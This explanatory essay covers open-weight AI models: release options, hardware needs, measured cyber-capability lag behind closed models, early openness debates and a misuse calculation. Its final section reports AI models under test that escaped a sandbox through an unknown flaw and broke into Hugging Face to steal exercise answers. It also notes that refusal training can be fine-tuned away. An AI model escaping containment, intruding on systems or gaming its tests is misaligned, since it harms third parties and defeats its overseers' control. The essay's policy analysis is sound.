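# Open-weight AI models: whether the danger depends on who controls them, and which restrictions on release protect anyone

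## What it means to publish an AI model's weights

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that computes with them. Training produces the weights, which determine how the model responds to users' requests. Some companies keep the weights on machines they control or authorise, and users send requests and get answers back. A model run this way is closed. Other companies put the weights on the internet for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. A *holder* of a model is anyone who can run it on their own machines. A closed model has one or a few holders, while an open-weight model can have as many as there are people with suitable hardware, and its developer has no reliable way to learn who they are.

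Open-weight models are still somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, trailing by about three months according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), but they are now widely used. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) cites figures from Vercel, whose gateway passes software developers' requests to many models. Open-weight models handled 7% of that traffic in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026. Developers who use a gateway shop around, so the open-weight share of all AI use is probably lower.

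### The parts of a model

A language model processes text in small pieces, roughly words or parts of words. It turns each piece into a list of numbers, puts the lists through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every piece that might come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. During training, another program goes through an enormous body of text, compares the model's prediction at each point with the actual next piece, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of pieces, the weights encode grammar, facts, programming skill and much else, though not in a form that a person could read by looking at them.

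Developers state a model's size as its number of parameters, which for most purposes means the same as weights. According to Gillin, open-weight models range from less than a billion parameters to nearly three trillion. Muse Spark Open, which Meta announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), has 816 billion. At two bytes per parameter, a common precision, its weights take up about 1.6 terabytes and would fit on an external disk from an ordinary shop.

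A complete model consists of its weights, the code that runs it, the code used to train it, and the training data. The code that runs the model sets out the layers and does the arithmetic, but it produces nothing useful without the weights. Anyone who has both can run the model on any request without asking permission. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples to add a skill or remove a restraint, at a small fraction of the original cost. The training code shows how the developer prepared the data and set the weights. The training data shows what the model learned from, and so where an error or prejudice may have come from.

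Data and training code matter most to people who want to understand a model. The Open Source Initiative, in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), gives the example of Olmo, a language model that the research institute Ai2 released in full, including its training data, its code and versions saved at different points in training. Researchers added new information to the training data and used the saved versions to track how the model memorised and forgot it. Nobody outside the developer could run that experiment if only the model's weights were public.

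### Open weight and open source

News reports often call all these models "open source", a term with a settled meaning in software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, has extended it to AI. Under version 1.0 of its AI definition, a developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. An open-weight release needs to include only the weights and the code needed to run them.

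Very few well-known models meet the definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of the data that the definition requires. Fully documented models include Olmo and one from a public consortium in Switzerland, which trained it on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

Some critics think even the definition is too lax. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security specialist Schneier (2024) objects that it lets developers keep training data secret. Schneier argues that this data is the real source code because it programs the neural network. The objection seems right on this point, since the definition asks only for a full description of any data the developer cannot share. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*,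 makes a different complaint, that open-weight releases benefit from the reputation of open source while offering few of its advantages.

These disputes are about transparency. Where the worry is harm, the weights matter more than everything else in a release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the weights result from a very resource-intensive training process, and that access to them lets somebody turn a model to a new purpose. Someone with the weights can start today without the data, while someone with only the data and training code must first pay for the training. Full publication does help a holder rich enough to repeat the training with changes, such as a state, but it adds little for nearly everyone else. Withholding the data hurts honest holders more, because it makes it harder for them to check whether anyone planted a hidden behaviour in a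 model they are about to rely on.

### The range of release

A company can keep a model entirely in-house, publish it with all its data, or choose one of several arrangements in between. The usual picture of these options comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which places systems from 2018 to 2022 on a six-level scale. The examples below are Solaiman's, classified by how each developer first released the system. The last column, added here, shows what power the developer keeps.

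| Level | What an outsider gets | Example | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a published description | DeepMind's Gopher | Everything |
| Gradual or staged | A smaller or limited version first, more later | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Hold back the later stages |
| Hosted | A web page or chat window | Midjourney, ChatGPT | Watch, filter, ban, repair, withdraw |
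| Cloud or API | A channel through which other software sends requests, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 | The same, and limit the rate of use |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B | Nothing that binds a copy |
| Fully open | Weights, code, data and documentation | GPT-J, BLOOM | Nothing that binds a copy |

Under vetted access, which Solaiman calls gating, a developer restricts a hosted service, an API or even a download to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. The developer can later revoke access to a hosted service, but not to a model someone has already downloaded. Solaiman regards gated downloads as technically unreliable because colleagues share files. Gating a download still deters some people.

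The word "gradient" fits what outsiders gain, since each level lets them see and do somewhat more. It fits the developer's control less well, because control declines slowly up to API access and then drops almost to nothing once the weights can be downloaded. Publishing the training data afterwards makes little difference to that control. A developer that has kept its weights can still publish them later, but it cannot withdraw them once they are published. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, beginning with the smallest, and could have stopped at any stage.

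Weights sometimes become available for download against the developer's will, so a closed model stays closed only while its developer keeps the weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked twelve days later.

### Who publishes and who does not

In Solaiman's survey, large companies were closing their language models, and the most open releases came from small organisations founded on a belief in openness. That division no longer holds. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and the model led all open-weight models in Raschka's comparison of early December 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in September under its own licence, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. DeepSeek and Alibaba are the other main Chinese publishers. *Hugging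 Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that other developers have built more than 170,000 derivative models on Alibaba's Qwen family.

In the United States, Meta had turned towards closed models but returned to publishing weights in October 2026 with Muse Spark Open, as Chen (2026) reported in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. Amazon (2026) published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, explaining that customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware or train it on their own data. Nvidia, which sells the chips that most of these models run on, publishes the Nemotron family. In France, Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 in October, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The leading closed models come from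 Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and OpenAI (GPT), which has also published weights under the name gpt-oss.

These names are a tiny part of what the label covers. Hugging Face, the website where most developers post their weights and which Nvidia bought in September 2026, hosts more than three million models. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, cites Hugging Face's summer report, which found that 1.5% of Hugging Face's model pages account for 99.2% of downloads. Among models of known size, those under a billion parameters make up 83% of all downloads to date, and those above 100 billion make up 1%. A rule aimed at open-weight models in general would thus fall mostly on small models that hardly anyone fears, while the argument about danger concerns a small number of very capable ones.

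### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that runs a closed model keeps control of it after launch. Every request passes through the company's machines, so it can watch for signs of misuse, meaning deliberate use of the model to cause harm. It can add filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. It can check who its customers are and ban those who break its rules. When someone finds a way past the safeguards, the company can fix them for all users at once. As a last resort, it can withdraw the model.

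When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses each of these powers over the copies that others hold. It sees no requests, because a holder's machine doesn't need to contact it. Filters can be distributed with the weights, but a holder can leave them switched off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. There are no accounts to ban. Nobody has to install a repaired version, and removing the original from a website doesn't affect copies already downloaded. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls the loss permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Every copy does carry whatever training put into the weights themselves, chiefly refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but AISI notes that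 people who have the weights can often undo it easily.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could only have published a corrected version and asked people to use it.

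The loss is less complete in practice, because many people use open-weight models through a hosting company without downloading them. A host can watch, filter and ban much as the developer of a closed model can. But users choose their host, and someone with something to hide can choose a careless one or run the model alone on a rented machine. A developer's powers over a closed model do not make it safe either. Solaiman notes that attackers can get around the controls on a system they can only query, and a company may fail to use the powers it has.

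Much of the appeal of open weights comes from the developer's loss of control. AISI notes that holders, such as hospitals or ministries, can run the model privately without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their task, and build on it knowing that no provider will change it or switch it off. Researchers can examine the weights directly, which some safety research requires. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that an open-weight model can belong to its user in a way that a rented service cannot, but grants that this also removes any gatekeeper between the model and a criminal. It is hard to see how a release could give legitimate users full independence while denying it to criminals.

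That difficulty raises two questions. The first is whether the danger of a capable model depends on who controls it. If a model is dangerous only when the wrong people control it, keeping the weights closed lets someone choose who does. A model that is dangerous in itself is also dangerous on its developer's machines, so keeping it closed determines only who takes the risk. It therefore matters a great deal whether a developer's judgement of the danger can be trusted, because in most cases the developer alone decides whether to publish. The second question is which restrictions on release protect anyone. A condition that only well-meaning holders obey burdens them without stopping anyone else. To be worthwhile, a restriction has to bind people who mean harm, or at least delay them long enough for others to prepare.

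## Who can run and change a published model

To run an open-weight model, a person needs a copy of the weights, the money to buy or rent a machine with enough memory, and some skill with computers. The number of people who can meet these conditions depends mostly on the model's size. Two models released in the summer of 2026 mark the ends of the size range. Meta built Muse Glimmer for home computers, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is nearly a hundred times as large.

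### A copy and enough memory

Downloading a published model is easier than running or changing it, and almost anyone can do it. The smallest version of Muse Glimmer's text model is a single 16.8-gigabyte file. Kimi K3 comes as 96 files, which Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, measured at 1,561 gigabytes. Downloading them would take about three and a half hours on a home connection of one gigabit per second, or a day and a half at 100 megabits per second. Paying customers may get to use a new model slightly before its weights are published. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot AI began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November.

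Memory is a more serious obstacle. A model writes its answer one piece of text, or token, at a time, and the computer has to consult the weights again for each. To do this at a useful speed it must hold them all in fast memory, preferably on the graphics chip. The amount needed is a simple product:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 30 billion weights takes up 60 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, more than an ordinary graphics card holds. Developers therefore round the weights to a coarser scale, a process called quantisation. At four bits, or half a byte, each weight can take only sixteen values, and the total falls to 15 gigabytes.

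Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the page that accompanies the compressed files, lists the model at 29.6 billion parameters. It offers a 16.8-gigabyte file for graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory and a 19.7-gigabyte file for cards with 32. Both files are slightly larger than the parameter count and precision alone would imply, because they also hold scaling factors and keep some weights at higher precision. Across 15 benchmarks, Meta measured an average loss from rounding of only 1.0% for the smaller file and 0.2% for the larger. On an Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, the smaller version generates 75 tokens a second, or 233 when a small second model predicts upcoming tokens. On a MacBook with an M4 Max chip it generates 24 tokens a second, still faster than most people read.

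The same calculation gives 1.4 terabytes for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and four-bit weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page. No personal computer has that much fast memory. K3 barely fits in one Nvidia server with eight B300 chips, and it needs at least sixteen of the earlier B200 chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Most of K3's weights are divided into 896 groups, known as experts. K3 uses sixteen of them for each token, so it computes with only 104 billion parameters at a time. This reduces the arithmetic but doesn't reduce the memory needed, since the next token may use different experts.

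Many models fall between these two. Z.ai's GLM-5, for instance, has 744 billion parameters, according to *Red Lines*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (Remler 2026).

| Model | Parameters | At two bytes each | At half a byte each | What can hold the compressed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 29.6 billion | 59 GB | 15 GB | One graphics card in a personal computer |
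| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 1.5 TB | 370 GB | A server with several data-centre chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | A server with eight B300 chips |

People limited to a personal computer get a weaker model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the smaller Muse Glimmer scores 83.5% and Kimi K3 scores 93.5%, according to their developers' pages. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can complete jobs by typing commands into a computer, they score 51.7% and 88.3%. The comparison is rough because the developers used different software around their models, but the smaller model seems to fall furthest behind in work that takes many steps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best of all models within a year. If that still holds, the memory requirement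 delays the owner of a good personal computer by about a year.

### Renting a machine or using a host

People can run a published model on rented servers. In July 2026 Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 rented H100 chips, an older type that vLLM did not list as suitable. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen would have been too few to hold even the weights. The model was ready for requests eleven minutes after the software started. The machines cost $64 an hour, which is $512 for an eight-hour day and about $46,000 for a month of continuous use. Hyperstack has an interest in making this look easy, and its engineers had to work out a set-up that the official instructions did not cover. Still, almost any company or criminal group could afford the price, and many individuals could afford it for a day. Export rules keep some customers, chiefly Chinese ones, from using the best chips.

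Most users of large open models don't need a whole server. A third-party host loads the weights onto its own machines and sells access by the token, which spreads the cost of the hardware among its customers. Nvidia, for example, offers Kimi K3 as a trial service under its own terms. Hosts also help developers that have too few chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights allowed other companies to serve the customers Moonshot lacked the capacity for.

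Anyone with a payment card can afford to use a hosted model by the token, without owning the hardware. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI itself charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which Willison notes is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Avoiding a host's scrutiny is more expensive. Running a very large model alone on rented machines costs hundreds of dollars a day, which may deter a bored teenager but probably not an organised gang.

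Running a published model also takes only modest skill now. Meta's page gives two commands that install the necessary program on a Mac or Linux computer and start Muse Glimmer, and it lists several applications that do the same for people who prefer not to type commands. Users can still run into problems, which Meta warns could take an hour to sort out. For example, the image version won't start without a particular setting. For Kimi K3, vLLM provides a ready-made software package and a single command for users who have one of the recommended servers. Running a model takes far less knowledge than building one, but a person who can run one may not know enough to do something harmful with its answers.

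### How far open models trail closed ones

Because so many people can run a published model, it matters a lot how soon open-weight models match the best closed ones. Until they do, a few companies can restrict the use of any ability found only in closed models, and defenders have time to prepare. In July 2026, AISI measured this delay for cyberattacks by comparing two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models of various ages.

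One part of the study tested models on 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, breaking into a website or attacking a cipher. Eighteen tasks suit a person with technical training but little experience of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner, and eight an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models of four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

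The other part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack. AISI's main simulated network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been one of the leading closed models for cyberattacks.

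AISI used these results to estimate the lag at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Real costs may differ from these list prices because AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers. DeepSeek V4-Pro's cheaper runs on the network also achieved less, because the model got stuck early.

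AISI acknowledges several limits of the study. It made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It regards the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalled in one, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. The results cover only cyberattacks, and they could not show whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

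*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on the same network on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. The two institutes also tested K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

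By autumn, open-weight models had reached this level. In September, Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete attacks on software flaws without human help. Anthropic had first announced this ability five months earlier, with Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but government testers at AISI reached a similar result with another open-weight model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's model, whose weights were published in November, matched a closed model from June on three new and better-defended networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held, while openly available models had become more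 capable.

### Why the estimates differ

Other researchers have reached different figures for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of cyber ability built by Epoch AI, a research group that also tracks models' general ability. Raschka estimated a lag of three months in general ability by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's score. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis, used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

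| Estimate | What was compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | AISI's own cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out, 93 days on 3 December |
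| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks of various abilities | 4–6 months on public questions, 8–10 on private ones |

The estimates differ partly because the counts start on different days. Raschka's 64 days became 93 only because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. AISI counted from one model's release to another's. Epoch AI seems to have counted back from October, since its newsletter, Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), compares the best open-weight model with closed models "from 6-7 months ago". The open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had announced in mid-August. Counting from that announcement would make the lag four or five months, well within AISI's range.

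The estimated lag also depends on which ability is measured. Epoch AI pooled about fifteen benchmarks for its cyber index, most of which test the ability to build attacks on known flaws, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. A jump that large distorts any lag measured in months, because an open-weight model just short of the new level will match only closed models from before the jump. It will seem to fall further behind every day, however fast it is improving. General ability has risen more evenly, which may be why estimates of the general lag are lower.

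The choice of questions probably also affects the measured gap. Public benchmark questions can get into training data, and developers can tune their models to them. If this has helped open-weight models more than closed ones, public tests understate the gap. The longer lag on private questions suggests that it has, though the lag could also be longer because the public and private benchmarks measure different things. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case every estimate based on public releases understates how far open-weight models trail the best models in existence.

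The cyber figures are the right ones for estimating how long defenders have to prepare, and four to seven months is a reasonable summary of them. None of these numbers shows whether an open-weight model is dangerous. Remler argues for judging Chinese models by what they can already do, because rankings make governments complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. The same argument applies to open-weight models from any country. Even if they stay five months behind closed models, much stronger tools will become widely available every year as long as the closed models keep improving rapidly.

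### Adapting a model and training its successor

The computation needed to change a model depends on how much a holder wants to change. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens the model learns from. If a developer trained a model on 30 trillion tokens and a holder fine-tunes it on 100 million, the equivalent of several hundred books, the original training took about 300,000 times as much computation. If the fine-tuning takes an hour, training the model from the beginning on the same machines would take about 34 years.

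Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it. In a common set-up, the training program uses about sixteen bytes for each parameter, because it stores corrections and running averages along with the weights. A 30-billion-parameter model would need about 480 gigabytes. A popular alternative keeps the published weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones, which takes little more memory than running the model. Hobbyists and small firms can therefore teach a model the vocabulary of a trade or the style of a company, and the same methods can remove its refusal training.

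A holder can also use a large model to improve a small one. Meta made Muse Glimmer by distillation, which means it trained the model on the answers of a stronger one, Muse Spark. Anyone who can run a very large open-weight model could do the same, and so pass some of its ability to a model that runs on machines ordinary people own.

Training a better model than the original is much harder, though having the weights gives a well-funded holder a large head start. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2 and wrote that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the long first phase on general text. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) likewise describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3. The weights of GLM-5.2 and K3 were already public when their developers made these improvements,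 so a state or large company with enough chips, suitable training tasks and experienced staff could have attempted the same without paying for the first phase. However, Z.ai got its results by greatly expanding post-training, which takes far more than a hobbyist's few hours of fine-tuning.

Nearly everyone who has a published model depends on a few well-equipped developers for each real advance. If those developers stopped publishing models, people could keep running and adapting the ones they already had, but would fall further behind with every new closed release.

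## Whether the danger lies in the model or in who holds it

A capable model can lead to harm in three ways. Someone can use it to hurt people on purpose (misuse). It can act against the wishes of whoever runs it (loss of control). And the few who hold the best models can gain so much power that nobody else can restrain them (domination). Misuse depends on who has the model, because it takes a person who wants to do harm. Loss of control can happen even to a well-meaning holder. Domination depends on how few holders there are, so keeping models closed can make it worse. People who disagree about open weights often weigh these dangers differently, and they already did in 2015, before any model was capable enough to be dangerous.

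### The 2015 argument for spreading AI widely

Sam Altman and Elon Musk launched OpenAI in December 2015 largely because they feared domination. In May 2015, Altman had written to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first, according to an email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes an interview the two gave to the journalist Steven Levy at the launch. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, and promised that it would be "useable by everyone instead of useable by, say, just Google".

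Levy asked whether this would also empower Dr. Evil. Musk said the founders had debated that question quite a bit. Altman answered that most humans are good and together keep the bad ones in check, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

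Good people outnumber bad ones, but that helps only if a person with an AI can stop an attacker who has the same AI. Altman's answer also treats an AI that goes out of control as one more bad actor for the other AIs to contain, which assumes that the others stay under control.

### The objection from loss of control

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, thought OpenAI's founders were worrying about the wrong danger. They asked who would use a superhuman AI, and so assumed that someone could control it. Alexander joked that if Dr. Evil turned out to control one, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because someone would have worked out how to control one.

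Alexander described a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as it takes to be confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope was that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give that side a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes the work so far, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon the AI is used.

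Alexander granted that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because the main question would then be who has it. But he doubted that a monopoly would be as bad as the founders feared, since governments tend to break up companies that become too strong. He argued that a company could become too powerful for its government to stop only if its AI improved very suddenly. In that case someone malicious could do the same with open research, so the research should not be shared openly.

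In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the question more systematically by separating two problems. The control problem is how to design an AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people such an AI empowers to use it for the common good. Bostrom used "openness" to mean releasing source code and publishing ideas promptly, at a time when hardly anyone was arguing about trained weights.

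Bostrom's main worry was that openness makes the race to develop AI closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be near the front. If an AI works but needs another six months to be made safe, a developer with a year's lead can finish the safety work and still be first, but one with a month's lead has to skip that work or let a less careful rival go first. The same problem arises with a safeguard that makes an AI slower.

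Bostrom also did not expect many AIs to keep one another in check. Having many competing humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet. AIs built from the same published design might also share a flaw and fail together. This risk applies even more to published weights than to published code, because every copy of a model starts with the same faults, and developers who build on it may inherit them.

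But Bostrom also thought that openness makes a small group less likely to take control of the future, and that it brings in outsiders who may improve safety research. Developers can fool themselves about an AI's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get less feedback on safety. He still tentatively judged that a closer race between developers would raise the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. In the year after OpenAI's launch, a Future of Life Institute post looked for a compromise because complete secrecy and complete openness both seemed really bad.

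### Why Alexander changed his mind

In August 2026, on his later blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander said he was neutral on open weights. He wrote that the critics of OpenAI's original plan "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They pictured AI as an algorithm that could leak and turn anyone who had it into a leading laboratory. Progress has instead required enormous computing power, so Dr. Amoral can download a finished model and use it but can't improve on it.

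This seems right for nearly all holders, but not for a state or large company that can afford to train a published model further. A weaker form of the 2015 objection still applies to them.

Alexander also relies on the lag of about six months that he estimates between closed and open models. Not even the large companies yet know how to make AI reliably do what people want, so he sees no sense in blaming hobbyists as if the companies had the problem under control. If the companies do solve it, their models will have six months to warn everyone and prepare before an equally capable open-weight model arrives. This argument holds only if the lag lasts and the leading companies solve the problem.

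Misuse troubles Alexander more, but he would not spend political effort on preventing it in advance. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but readily reacts to them, so early action is worth demanding only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He counts a hostile superintelligence as such a case because it would hide its intentions until it could win. Action on criminal hacking can wait, since governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. He thinks the same of bioterrorism, though with less confidence. He expects AI to double the deadliness of attacks before multiplying it a thousandfold, and a slightly deadlier attack would be enough to cause a panic. But he concedes that such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there may be no attempt between those two points.

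Nobody can recall published weights, which is a further problem with waiting for a serious attack before restricting releases. A ban could then stop later releases, but people would still have copies of the model that made the attack possible. Waiting works only if the first disaster comes from a model weak enough that the world could live with its copies indefinitely.

### Misuse as a calculation

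The expected harm from misusing a model over some period is roughly a product of four quantities:

expected harm from misuse = people with access × share who are hostile × share of those not stopped × harm per success

"Not stopped" covers every reason an attempt might fail: the model can refuse, a filter can block the request, the developer can ban the account, the police can intervene, the victim can be well defended, or the attacker can be incompetent. The numbers below are invented and compare the same model over a year as a hosted service and as a published file.

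| | Hosted only | Published | Published ÷ hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | 10 million | 20 million | 2 |
| Share who are hostile | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 2 |
| Share of those not stopped | 5% | 80% | 16 |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $2 million | 1 |
| Expected harm | $10 million | $640 million | 64 |

In this example, five of the hosted model's 100 hostile users succeed, compared with 320 of the published model's 400. Publication doubles access because other companies can offer the model more cheaply and in more places. It also doubles the hostile share of users because people who fear a ban or a record of their requests prefer a model they can run alone. But most of the difference comes from the loss of the developer's safeguards. If half of the hostile users had already been getting past those safeguards, publication would have multiplied the harm by 6.4 instead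 of 64.

The last quantity depends mainly on the model. If each successful misuse of a weak model did $2 of damage, publishing the model would still multiply the harm by 64, but only from $10 to $640. Publication therefore matters a great deal only for models that can do serious damage. Serious harm from misuse requires both a capable model and a hostile user, so the danger does not lie in either one alone.

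An average can also hide the worst cases. Suppose that one success in 10,000 caused $100 billion of damage, as a man-made epidemic might. This would add $10 million to the average harm per success and multiply both totals by six, to $60 million and $3.84 billion. Five-sixths of the expected harm would then come from an event that would not happen in most years. People who argue from experience so far and people who argue from the worst case can therefore agree on the figures for ordinary crime and still disagree about whether to publish a model.

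The calculation leaves out what hostile people could have done without this model. It also holds the harm per success constant, although publishing the model might lower that harm by giving defenders access to it, or raise it by letting attackers fine-tune it.

### Harm that needs no hostile user

Alexander's Dr. Amoral wishes nobody any harm, so the misuse calculation counts him as zero. Loss of control needs a term of its own, to be added to the one for misuse:

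expected harm from loss of control = tasks run × chance that the model goes beyond what it was asked to do × share of those cases not contained × harm per case

None of the quantities here measures anyone's intentions. The holder still matters, because a careful holder can make the model less likely to misbehave and more likely to be caught if it does. A case from July 2026 shows how much both can matter. It happened at a well-resourced company that meant no harm and was running closed models on its own machines.

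On 16 July the model-sharing site Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system had run the whole attack, and the log of its actions held more than 17,000 events. The system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that it had tampered with the public models. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police but didn't know which model was behind it. The company considered two possibilities, both of which would have been misuse: a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model without safeguards.

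The intruders were OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had been testing several of them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse requests and left off the filters it applies to customers' requests. The test machines had no direct connection to the internet, but the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in a program that fetched software for them. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the exercises, broke in and took them from its database.

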